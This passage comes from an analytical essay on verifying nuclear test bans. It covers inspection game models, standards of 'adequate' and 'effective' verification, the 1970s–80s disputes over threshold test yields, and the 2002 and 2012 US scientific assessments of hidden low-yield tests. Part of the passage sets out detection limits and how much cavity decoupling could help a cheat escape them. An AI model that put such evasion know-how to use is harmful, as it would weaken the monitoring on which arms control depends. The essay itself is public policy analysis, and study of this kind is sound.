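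In this game, inspectors catch the cheat only one time in nine, when both players act in the first period. The cheat tests successfully four times in nine and complies four times in nine. Inspection helps mostly by deterring tests, so a poor record of catching violators would not show that the inspections were useless.

The arms control problems of the 1960s grew into a small branch of game theory, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution. With *n* periods, *m* inspections and one intended violation, the value to the cheat is

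*V* = B(*n* − 1, *m*) / [B(*n*, 0) *b*^*m* + B(*n*, 1) *b*^(*m* − 1) + … + B(*n*, *m*)],

where B(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways of choosing *m* things from *n*, and *b* is the penalty for being caught, measured against a gain of 1. Dresher's case has *n* = 2 and *m* = *b* = 1, so *V* = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

With 7 inspections over 75 periods, a cheat that loses as much from discovery as it gains from success has an expected payoff of 0.82, where a successful test is worth 1. If the loss is ten times the gain, the expected payoff falls to 0.23. It stays positive because a patient cheat can wait for the inspectors to use up their quota. If the inspectors could instead choose seven events at random after the year was over, the tenfold penalty would be just enough to make a single test unprofitable. A fixed annual quota therefore deters less when the cheat can see the inspections being used up.

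Von Stengel also covers cheats who need several successes. With three periods, one inspection and equal stakes, a cheat who needs one test has an expected payoff of 1/2. If only the second successful test brings any reward, the expected payoff falls to 1/4. The inspector's best strategy is the same in both cases, so inspectors could follow it even though they would not know how many tests they had already missed.

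Inspectors can do better by announcing in advance how likely they are to visit. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, credits this idea to the mathematician Michael Maschler, who thought an inspector could reasonably announce such a policy but a violator could not. In the two-period game, suppose the inspector commits to visiting in the first period with a probability slightly above 1/3. The cheat then does better to wait, and tests only if the inspector has already used the visit. This lowers the probability of a violation from 5/9 to about 1/3.

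### After detection

So far *L*, the loss from getting caught, has been a placeholder. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later headed the arms control agency, thought governments had given it far too little thought. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would deter violators only if they expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. He returned to the consequences of detection a year later in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

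*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not keep them up if they interfered with policies it cared about more. That left military responses. The injured country could restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, in this case by testing again. But if a cheat expects nothing worse, its view is, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even," and it may as well try.

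In the formula, restoration makes *L* close to zero, so nothing short of certain discovery is enough. Iklé's point is a little too strong, because a cheat who values the treaty loses something when it collapses. But it is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have lost much. Nitze had told Kennedy that open testing by both sides would gradually erode the American lead. If he was right, the prospect that made a ban attractive to Washington also gave Moscow less reason to fear the ban's collapse.

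Iklé therefore wanted responses that would leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. He thought the injured country should treat the violation as evidence of hostile intentions and increase its military spending. For this threat to be credible, the country had to show that it was ready to pay for the increase and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would do this.

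The Joint Chiefs of Staff had similar doubts in July 1963 about the limited treaty, under which the United States would have no inspectors in the Soviet Union. Unless a violation was flagrant, they expected three obstacles to withdrawal. American experts would have to agree firmly that a violation had occurred. The government would need clear, usable evidence to prove it to the world. It would also have to show that the violation had harmed American security enough to justify leaving, while friendly and neutral countries urged it to overlook the matter.

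Each obstacle reduces the chance that discovery leads to a response. If the chance of proving a violation to American officials is 20 per cent, and the chance of getting past each of the three obstacles is 80 per cent, the chance of a response is only about 10 per cent. Lippitz and Strait therefore counted only detections that lead to a response, on the assumption that a cheat cares little about the others. That assumption may go too far, because a government that privately concluded its rival was cheating could step up its own laboratory work or watch more closely without proving anything to anyone.

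Secrecy made the second obstacle worse. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial, but much of the best American evidence came from a network that the Chiefs did not want to declassify. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a study of verification by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, adds that judging whether a suspicious signal amounts to a violation is far more subjective than recording it, and depends on the political mood. Roberts notes that allies may also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

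The third obstacle applies directly to small tests. The usual reason for tolerating them is that they would hardly affect the military balance, but if one were detected, that same reason would make it hard to show that the violation justified withdrawal. A small test offers the cheat a small *G*, but it also carries a small *L*, and deterrence depends on the ratio between them. Iklé would have punished the violator for what the breach revealed about its intentions, whatever the yield. The Chiefs' condition, a willingness to withdraw on reasonable evidence, came close to this because it did not require proof of damage.

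## What do "adequate" and "effective" verification mean?

Iklé wanted the injured country to punish any proven violation, whatever its yield. In the 1970s American governments adopted a more lenient standard, which they called "adequate" verification. Monitoring had to reveal violations in time only if they threatened American security. In the 1980s the Reagan administration changed the word to "effective" and said it was demanding more. Officials developed both standards mainly for missile treaties, and neither applies neatly to nuclear tests.

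### Adequate verification and the double bind

Richard Nixon, in *Letter From President Nixon* (1969), set out his terms for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in which the United States and the Soviet Union were to negotiate limits on long-range weapons. He told his negotiator, Gerard Smith, that he would accept limits on American forces only if he was sure of detecting Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He didn't expect certainty, but the margin of doubt had to be reasonable, and he would decide what was reasonable. He also wanted to be able to show the public that the Soviet Union was complying, so that later presidents would not inherit quarrels over cheating. (They inherited a good many.)

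*The politics of verification*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass in a 1985 SIPRI book, describes the standard used under Nixon, Ford and Carter. A treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to "respond effectively". In 1977, Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms control agency. The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

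In 1961 Harold Brown worried that the Soviet Union might already be three years into a secret test programme. By 1979 he was Carter's secretary of defense and had to defend the SALT II treaty before the Senate. In testimony that Krass quotes, Brown said that a "double bind" deterred Soviet cheating. He argued that cheating small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter militarily, and so hardly worth the political risk. The United States would detect anything larger in time to act.

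Brown did not claim certainty. The Congressional Research Service (1982) cites his testimony to explain why specialists avoided the word "verifiability", which suggested something absolute, and rated adequacy at five levels of confidence from high to very low. He also relied on weapons programmes being slow. The United States had just lost two posts in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests, and in April 1979 The New York Times reported his view that regaining the ability "to verify adequately" would take about a year, but that the Soviet Union would need several years to complete a programme that broke the treaty.

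*SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, quantified this argument. A new missile had to go through development, testing, production and deployment, all of which American sensors could observe. If each stage had an even chance of escaping notice, the whole programme would have a 6 per cent chance of doing so, and would take at least ten years. As with a series of hidden tests, this calculation is correct only if the chances are independent.

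A small nuclear test gives monitors much less evidence, perhaps only one faint signal. If they miss it, they may see nothing more until the designers' work appears in a new weapon. Brown's double bind also assumes that the smallest violation that matters is larger than the smallest one monitors can catch, which is a safer assumption for missiles than for tests. If a 1-kiloton test taught designers something important and the network could identify only tests above 3 kilotons, a country could gain a lot by cheating without being caught. Applying Brown's argument to a test ban therefore requires showing separately that tests below the threshold are worth little.

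### What "effective" added

Reagan's officials rejected the older standard because they believed the Soviet Union broke treaties even where it gained nothing militarily. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011) explains that they thought the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate agreements at will, so it also had to detect violations that called only for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted treaties written to make ambiguous situations less likely. In practice this meant more on-site inspection, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

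Paul Nitze gave the best-known definition of effective verification in a December 1987 speech defending that year's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the speech, preserved with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. He said this was what Reagan meant by the term. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, quotes a fuller version, in which the response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

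Ford adds that for James Baker, secretary of state when the two countries negotiated the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, verification also had to reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to American security. Officials still used both tests in 2010, when they defended a successor agreement in *The New START Treaty*.

| | "Adequate" | "Effective" (Nitze) | Baker's addition |
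|---|---|---|---|
| Size of violation | Significant military risk, or an effect on the strategic balance | Militarily significant | Marginal, but part of a pattern |
| Chance of detection | High confidence, no figure | High confidence, no figure | No figure |
| Time to detect | Early enough to respond | Early enough to respond | No deadline |
| Response | Effective | Effective | Not specified |
| Violator's benefit | Offset the risk it creates | Deny it | Not specified |

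Nitze's standard is very close to the one it replaced. Woolf found the two "quite similar" in practice, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty, and her summary of "effectively verifiable" would describe "adequately verifiable" equally well. Krass dismissed the new word in 1985 as "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". Baker's later addition did make the standard stricter, because a system that must find patterns of minor breaches has to collect more evidence and will raise more false alarms. The demand for on-site inspection was also a real change, though it concerned the means of verification more than the standard.

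None of the definitions specifies how likely detection has to be. Krass asks whether a government should insist on about a 90 per cent chance of detection or assume that 30 per cent would deter a cheat, and he thinks there is no objective answer. The definitions also don't specify what counts as significant, which depends on how many weapons the two sides have. Ford thought that China, which then had perhaps 200 to 300 weapons, would not upset the balance by secretly building up material for 30 more. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two would be serious.

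The other side has to detect a violation, agree on what it has found, and respond before the violation produces a military benefit. The Panofsky panel thought the Soviet Union could take the lead after 36 months of extensive secret testing. The United States needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests after the Soviet series of 1961 began. At that pace, the United States had to discover a secret programme by about month 28 if resuming tests was a sufficient response, or by month 4 if it also needed two years of its own tests to catch up.

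"Deny the benefit" is the hardest part to apply to a nuclear test. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide an INF missile, but it could not test the missile, train troops to use it or maintain a base for it without being noticed. The press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* says he told the Senate that such a force would become steadily less reliable. Test data don't decay like that, and no one can take the knowledge back from the weapon designers. If the phrase means depriving the cheat of everything it learned, no test ban could meet the standard once a single useful test had escaped notice. If it means keeping the knowledge from becoming a military advantage, the United States could meet it by matching the new weapon or making it useless, which is hardly different from offsetting the risk.

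### The case for near-perfect verification

Many critics of SALT thought treaty verification should be able to detect almost any violation, however small. Their first reason was that unpunished violations encourage more. One critic quoted by Krass warned that if the United States tolerated "non-adherence in small things", it would lose its credibility when it insisted on adherence in large ones. On this view, a trivial violation is worth detecting because it shows how the other government regards its promises.

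Small breaches can also add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that a series of incremental violations could change the military balance. Krass, who did not share these critics' views, gives an example from a proposal to stop producing nuclear explosive material. Its backers called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Although this was only one per cent a year, the total was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown remarked that a president who accepted that as adequate would probably make the front page of the New York Times.

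Dewey stressed the difference between open and closed societies. Moscow could learn much about American compliance from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had to depend on satellites and intercepted signals. A large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence had no reason to look there. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, so the critics were right about the most prominent case.

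They also doubted that Washington would act on what it found. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, the United States had failed since 1961 to penalize the Soviet Union for its violations. The INF Treaty's later history partly supports this doubt. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States was still considering military responses in late 2017. It did not withdraw until August 2019. Better verification would have done little to shorten this delay, because the delay came after detection.

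The most extreme critics were not reassured when monitoring found no violations. One of them, Amrom Katz, said, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass calls this a tautology, since it would be true of any country, honest or not, and he points out that no amount of evidence can prove the complete absence of cheating. Still, Katz had a point about weak monitoring. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country is testing in secret. If the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a test programme and finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If the chance of detection is only 30 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 15 per cent.

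### Krass's reply

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his SIPRI book, Krass argues that disputes over verification like this one are often surrogates for disagreements about military doctrine and whether arms control is a good idea. People who believe that nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter an attack tolerate small violations, because they think a country that can always retaliate has little to fear from a rival's small gains. Those who think even a slight superiority helps a country coerce others want to catch every violation. On this account, the two groups could agree completely about what satellites and seismometers can detect and still disagree about the treaty.

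Good evidence supports this. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with SALT, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on much the same evidence. Krass also reports that Nixon told Smith to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept this. If so, the demand was a way to avoid a ban.

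Events after 1985 are a fairer test of Krass's argument, since he could not have chosen them to support it. In 2002 the Bush administration signed a treaty with Russia on strategic warheads without any verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told senators that neither side had any interest in evading it, and that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's. Woolf concludes that Washington would have had no reason to respond even if Russia had broken the treaty. Russia had not become much easier to monitor, but American officials stopped demanding verification because they no longer cared about small differences between the two forces. In 2010, according to The Washington Times (2010), a Pentagon official testified that even large-scale Russian cheating would not affect American submarines at sea, while Senator Christopher Bond said the Obama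 administration was taking the country "down a dangerous path".

However, this argument explains why people hold their views about verification without showing that the strict view is wrong. Krass concedes that verification does little to deter a country from stretching a treaty's limits to test the other side's reaction, which is the behaviour the critics complained about. His own preference for judging violations by their military significance also rests on a doctrine, as he more or less acknowledges when he says the debate should be about doctrine.

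Brown had the better answer to those who wanted near-perfect verification. When a senator told him that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if he came home and said he had been "adequately faithful", Brown replied that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". Dewey himself warned that even on-site inspection might not provide enough confidence in Soviet compliance. A government that insists on near-certainty will therefore sign very few treaties, and, as Rusk had argued in 1963, having no treaty also carries risks.

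### Should a treaty ban what nobody can detect?

One way to avoid the problem is to ban only tests that monitors can detect, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in February 1963. They wrote that below magnitude 4.0, a comprehensive ban would amount to "an unpoliced moratorium", which the United States would respect and the Soviet Union might not. If the treaty allowed small tests, both countries could hold them, and neither would gain anything by doing so in secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argues more generally that an inability to detect treaty violations may create an incentive to commit them.

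The American proposal of 1960 to exempt underground tests below magnitude 4.75 had come close to what the Chiefs wanted. The moratorium on smaller tests that the Soviet Union asked for in return would have been unpoliced in the Chiefs' sense. Seismologists can check a magnitude limit without knowing the yield, but this one would have treated the two countries unequally, since it allowed about four times as much yield in Nevada as at Semipalatinsk.

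The limit would also have given a cheat an excuse. A 10-kiloton explosion packed tightly in rock at Semipalatinsk would register about magnitude 5.2, well over the limit. In a large enough salt cavity, it would register about 3.4, and anyone who recorded it would probably take it for a small, lawful test. Under a total ban, the same signal would be evidence of a violation once it was identified as an explosion.

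The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited yield instead, allowing both sides underground weapon tests of up to 150 kilotons. Explosions near that size were easy to detect, but seismologists now had to work out their yield from their magnitude. The negotiators expected some difficulty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

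The Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years, though both governments said they would respect the limit. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The charge depended on how much Soviet rock differed from Nevada's. A lawful 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would register about magnitude 6.1, according to the formula for that site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would get roughly 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. American officials allowed for some difference between the sites, and the argument was over how much. Even with the right formula, random error would make about half of all tests of exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit.

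Sykes and Evernden had already argued that reports of Soviet violations came from converting magnitude to yield incorrectly. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. That year American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk with a cable buried near the device, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. A protocol signed in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

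The affair only partly fits Krass's thesis. Politics probably helped to keep the accusation alive, but the disagreement was about a physical quantity, and better measurements did much to settle it. The affair better fits another of his conclusions, that a total ban on an activity is easier to verify than a limit on it. Nitze made the same point in his 1987 speech when he explained that START would need more inspection than the INF Treaty because START limited the number of weapons instead of banning them, as the INF Treaty did. A limit on tests also leaves a lawful reason for drilling crews to work and test sites to operate.

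In 1996 negotiators agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. As late as 1995 the United States had wanted to exempt experiments that released the energy of a few pounds of high explosive, and other nuclear powers had favoured higher limits. Because the treaty sets the limit at zero, proving a violation requires showing only that an explosion was nuclear, not that it exceeded a permitted yield. Some ambiguity remains at the lowest yields, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion and countries can still use their test sites for experiments that stop short of one.

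The negotiators knew they were banning more than they could detect, since they had designed the monitoring network to catch explosions of about 1 kiloton. The Chiefs' 1963 objection therefore applies to this treaty too, and senators were still arguing about how serious it was when they rejected the treaty in 1999.

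## What do later studies say hidden tests could achieve?

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it for two years. Its chairman, Jesse Helms, thought the treaty was "scarcely more than a sham" as a way of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Democrats pressed for a vote in the summer of 1999, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered them one on 30 September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty was soon so far short of the 67 votes it needed that many senators on both sides tried to postpone the vote. Several others refused, and on 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present".

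John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, raised three objections to the treaty in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999). He argued that the United States could not verify compliance with confidence, that it could not keep its own warheads safe and reliable without tests, and that the administration had exaggerated what the treaty would do against proliferation. On verification, he could cite William Cohen, the secretary of defense and a supporter of the treaty, who had confirmed to the committee that the United States would not be able to detect low-yield tests. The intelligence agencies had also decided to replace their 1997 estimate of American monitoring, but did not expect to finish the new one until late 1999 or early 2000. Another senator, who favoured limits on testing, told the Senate that verification was "reasonably effective" but would miss some low-yield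 weapons, according to the Congressional Record. The two sides mostly agreed that small tests could escape detection, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

Six days before the vote, Spring (1999) argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that an elaborate monitoring system would mislead people into taking a lack of evidence as proof that nobody was cheating. This warning is fair for explosions of a few tons, but much less so for explosions of several kilotons, which the system would almost certainly record.

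The treaty's opponents probably had a stronger argument than verification. Six former secretaries of defense told the Senate's leaders that the treaty's "one dominant, inescapable result" would be declining confidence in American warheads. But they also argued, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that tests below 1 kiloton could escape detection and still be "militarily useful to the testing state". Two scientific committees later examined that claim in detail.

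### The committees and their questions

The physicist John Holdren chaired the committee that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The committee included Wolfgang Panofsky, who had led Kennedy's panel in 1961, and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. Ten years later the National Research Council published an update by a committee chaired by the physicist Ellen Williams. Garwin served again, alongside Bruce Tarter, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Linton Brooks, who had run the US nuclear weapons programme.

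The 2012 committee had to judge whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, how well it could detect foreign tests, and what people and equipment it would need to sustain both abilities. The committee also had to assess what other countries could gain by testing below the detection limit or by returning openly to full-yield tests.

The 2002 committee compared secret cheating under a treaty with full compliance and with having no treaty at all. It thought that if everyone could test freely, other countries would make more progress than the United States, which had held more than 1,000 tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. Nitze had made much the same argument to Kennedy in 1962. The committee worried even more about the indirect effects of open testing. If the main nuclear powers resumed testing, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons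 might break down, and many more countries might test until they had hydrogen bombs. The National Academy of Sciences therefore concluded that the worst case without a treaty was far more dangerous than the worst case of cheating under one.

### What the networks could detect

By 2012 most of the seismic stations in the treaty's International Monitoring System were working, although the treaty was not in force. The National Research Council credited the main stations with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe or North Africa. The Joint Chiefs' figure for the Soviet Union in 1963 was 4.0. For small explosions in hard, stable rock the Council used the formula

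*m* = 4.45 + log *Y*,

which gives a yield of 0.09 kilotons, or 90 tons, at magnitude 3.4. The same formula gives about 350 tons at magnitude 4.0, but the Joint Chiefs had believed that a test in granite would need 1,000 tons to reach that magnitude. The limit is therefore about eleven times lower than the one they thought they had. Better instruments account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of nearly three is the correction for hard Soviet rock.

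The Council also calculated the limit from the cheat's point of view, as Gilpatric had suggested in 1963. It assumed that a cheat would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of detection.

| Network and place | Yield with a 90% chance of detection | Yield with a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| International system, less well covered regions | 200 tons | 90 tons |
| International system, Asia, Europe and North Africa | 90 tons | 35 tons |
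| Networks within about 1,600 km | 20 tons | 6 tons |
| Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site | 5–15 tons | 2–5 tons |

These figures are for explosions packed tightly in hard, stable rock. Where the rock absorbs more of the signal, the yields are two and a half to four times higher. Even if each test had only a 10 per cent chance of being detected, a country that held six would have only a 53 per cent chance of escaping detection every time, assuming the tests were independent.

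Decoupling would raise the yield a cheat could hide, but by much less than officials had feared in 1963. The National Research Council concluded that on these continents a cheat would have to stay below 1 kiloton even with full decoupling, and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. This is partly because nearby stations record high-frequency waves, which a cavity muffles less. According to calculations the Council cites, decoupling would weaken the low-frequency waves from a 10-kiloton explosion by a factor of 70, but waves of 10 cycles per second by a factor of only about 15. The break-up of the Soviet Union also left Russia without any old explosion cavity in salt large enough to muffle a 1-kiloton explosion. By the Council's figures, a cheat using a salt cavity could in theory reach 2.5 kilotons if only distant stations were recording. The Council warned against treating that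 as a practical possibility, since nobody has ever muffled an explosion that large so well.

These limits are all for detecting a test, and identifying one is harder. The National Research Council said seismologists still needed to work out the identification limits for nearby networks. It thought on-site inspectors would probably find evidence of a test above 100 tons if they knew the precise location and nobody obstructed them. But no country can demand such an inspection until the treaty comes into force, and even then 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it.

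Distant instruments are practically useless for detecting explosions below about 1 ton. Most hydronuclear tests are this small, because the chain reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off. A country could conduct such a test inside a steel vessel, and the National Research Council thought that even inspectors stationed nearby might struggle to distinguish it from a lawful experiment.

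### What each range of yields could offer

Both committees drew up tables that matched yields to the types of weapon a country could develop. A boosted weapon is a fission bomb in which a small amount of fusion fuel raises the yield. A simplified version of the 2012 table follows. Experienced countries can also do everything listed for inexperienced ones.

| Yield | Chance of hiding it | Inexperienced countries | Experienced countries |
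|---|---|---|---|
| No chain reaction (lawful) | Not relevant | Simple, bulky fission weapons | Limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Likely to stay hidden | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests; checks on some unboosted designs |
| 1–100 tons | Depends strongly on place | Safety tests; work on unboosted weapons | Weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor without evasion, better with it | Improved fission designs | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1 kiloton; checks on design software |
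| 1–10 kilotons | Unlikely to stay hidden | First work on low-yield boosted weapons | Full tests of some low-yield hydrogen bombs |
| Above 10 kilotons | Impossible to hide | Eventually, boosted weapons and hydrogen bombs | New kinds of hydrogen bomb |

In 2002 the committee estimated that the largest test a country could hide was 1 to 2 kilotons. Ten years later its successor thought that even Russia or China was unlikely to be able to hide a 1-kiloton test with high confidence, especially if it was part of a series. The Joint Chiefs' 1963 table had assigned many of the most useful experiments to tests below 3 kilotons. By the later estimate, most of that range is too large to hide reliably.

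### Who can hide a test, and who would gain

The National Academy of Sciences found that experienced countries were the most likely to conduct small tests undetected and the most able to learn from them. But the only such countries that worried the United States were Russia and China, which could already do enormous damage to it with weapons they had tested, so the new knowledge would add little to the threat. An inexperienced country could become much more dangerous by testing, but only with explosions too large and too numerous to hide.

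A country with little testing experience would find it harder to hide a nuclear test. Building a cavity that muffles an explosion without leaking radioactive gas takes practice. Designing a device with a very low yield also takes considerable skill, and a beginner might get a much larger explosion than planned. The country could start with tiny tests and work upwards, but each extra test would use scarce plutonium or uranium and add to the risk of detection.

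The finding applies well to Russia. If its tests went undetected, it might be able to develop light tactical weapons with yields of up to 1 or 2 kilotons. It could also do some of the work on a fission trigger for a new strategic warhead in secret, but it would then have to test the trigger with the rest of the weapon at yields well above anything it could hide. The new warhead would perform much like those it already had.

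The two committees differed somewhat on tactical weapons. In 2002 the Academy thought Russia would find it difficult to be sure of the yield of a new 10- to 100-ton weapon without testing it. By 2012 the National Research Council had little doubt that Russia could adapt its older designs into new tactical weapons of low yield and deploy them untested. If so, Russia would gain even less by cheating, but the treaty would also restrain it less.

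China fits the general finding less well than Russia does, since it has the experience to hide a small test and probably more to learn from one. It had conducted only 45 tests, so it had more room to improve its warheads than Russia did, and lighter warheads would have made it easier to put several on each missile. The Academy replied that tests of 1 to 2 kilotons were too small to develop a new strategic warhead, and that China could put several warheads on its missiles using types it had already tested. The Chinese force did grow without any open tests. The Academy counted about 20 intercontinental missiles in 2002, while the Pentagon reported 50 to 75 in 2010 and 2011, though the Pentagon's figure includes some of more limited range. This growth supports the Academy's view that China did not need tests to expand its force, but it doesn't show what small tests might have added. The Council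 said it was unclear how China might use them.

A new nuclear state could build a simple fission bomb without any test, as Fetter had argued. The United States used an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs of a similar type without testing them. The Academy thought a beginner would have to test repeatedly at well above a kiloton to develop boosted weapons, and could not reliably hide those tests. But it acknowledged that a series of tests of 1 to 2 kilotons might, with difficulty, produce a somewhat lighter fission bomb that was easier to deliver by missile or military aircraft, which would complicate American operations in a conflict like the 1991 Gulf War. Its summary conclusion that a beginner could not cross any threshold that mattered therefore depends on the beginner being unable to hide such a series. The Academy expected a cautious beginner to stay below 100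 tons, where it would learn much less.

India falls between these cases. The Academy thought India might hide a decoupled test of up to about 1 kiloton, and that a few more tests would improve its weapons proportionally much more than the same number would improve Russia's or China's. Tests of that size would still not be enough to develop boosted weapons or hydrogen bombs.

In practice, countries that recently developed nuclear weapons have tested them openly. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton. The Congressional Research Service reports that a station in South America recorded the seismic waves, and that a Canadian station later collected a trace of radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion. These detections showed that the monitoring system worked, but North Korea had made no effort to hide the test. A government that wants its rivals to know it has the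 bomb loses much of the political value of a test by keeping it secret.

### The critics' case

Some weapons scientists considered tests well below a kiloton more valuable than the committees did. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, wrote that tests with yields of tons to hundreds of tons could give "high confidence" that a device would work when scaled up to strategic yields. The 2012 committee, by contrast, judged that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton each before they could deploy a strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested.

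Outsiders can't fully judge this dispute because the evidence about weapon design is classified. But other experts repeatedly mentioned a yield of 500 tons. In 1995 the JASON group, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that a 500-ton limit would let American scientists study the start of boosting, a critical step in making a hydrogen bomb's trigger work. Two years later Tarter told Congress that 500 tons was the smallest test that would help validate the tools for assessing how weapons perform. Both described using such tests to study existing weapons and check calculations, a more modest claim than Foster's.

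A 500-ton test is close to the limit of what a cheat could hide. If decoupling in hard rock reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, as the Council assumed, the explosion would look like one of 12 to 25 tons. Distant stations would probably miss it, while nearby networks' chance of detecting it would range from more than 10 percent to about 90 percent. So the critics were right that an explosion of useful size might escape detection, at least once and in the right place, but repeating it several times near good stations would be a large risk.

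A different objection was that small tests would matter more if only one side conducted them. Russia might keep its warheads reliable by cheating while the United States obeyed the treaty and lost confidence in its own. The six former secretaries pointed out that about a third of the American designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems found after deployment. They also warned that the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses experiments and computer simulation in place of tests, would take at least ten years to mature.

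The Academy accepted that this would be a real disadvantage, but only if the United States could not maintain its warheads without tests, and it judged that the United States could. In 2012, after the ten years had passed, the National Research Council found that the programme had found and fixed significant problems and was doing better than the earlier committee had expected. It attached conditions, including enough money and better data on how warheads were ageing. The Academy added that secret Russian tests for reliability might be less dangerous than the alternatives, because if Russia doubted its warheads, it might build more of them or leave the treaty. Even so, the significance of a hidden Russian test depends partly on how well the American laboratories can maintain warheads without tests.

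Critics also argued that foreign designers might want weapons that Americans had not valued. Foster thought Russian low-yield weapons with little fallout could make allies doubt American protection in a crisis. Kathleen Bailey and Robert Barker, two former officials, wrote that 1 or 2 kilotons delivered accurately against a city would cause massive damage, so a new nuclear state did not need a hydrogen bomb to threaten its neighbours.

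Some historical evidence supports this. During the moratorium of 1958–61, the United States conducted 46 hydronuclear tests, all to resolve safety problems in weapons already in production. Russian experts report about 90 Soviet tests of this kind up to 1990, some of which gave designers basic data on how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. The National Research Council concluded that such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal, but probably not develop strategic capabilities beyond its past experience. It could not identify any significant advantage a country would gain from tests below 1 ton.

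The Council's reply on tactical weapons was narrower. It agreed that new Russian tactical weapons could threaten American allies, but said Russia could build them with or without the treaty. It added that the United States could respond without testing because it already had, or could produce, weapons at least as capable. This is a good answer for an American senator deciding whether to approve the treaty, but it is less reassuring for a country on Russia's border, which would face the new weapons whether or not the United States needed a test to match them.

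Robert Monroe, a former director of the Defense Nuclear Agency, rejected public studies of verification altogether. He argued that they will always make verification look better than it is, because scientists publish every advance in detection while cheats work on evasion in absolute secrecy. This bias may well exist, but some monitoring is also secret, and the Council considered American national systems generally better than the international network that it based its published limits on.

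### Simulation and the value of a small test

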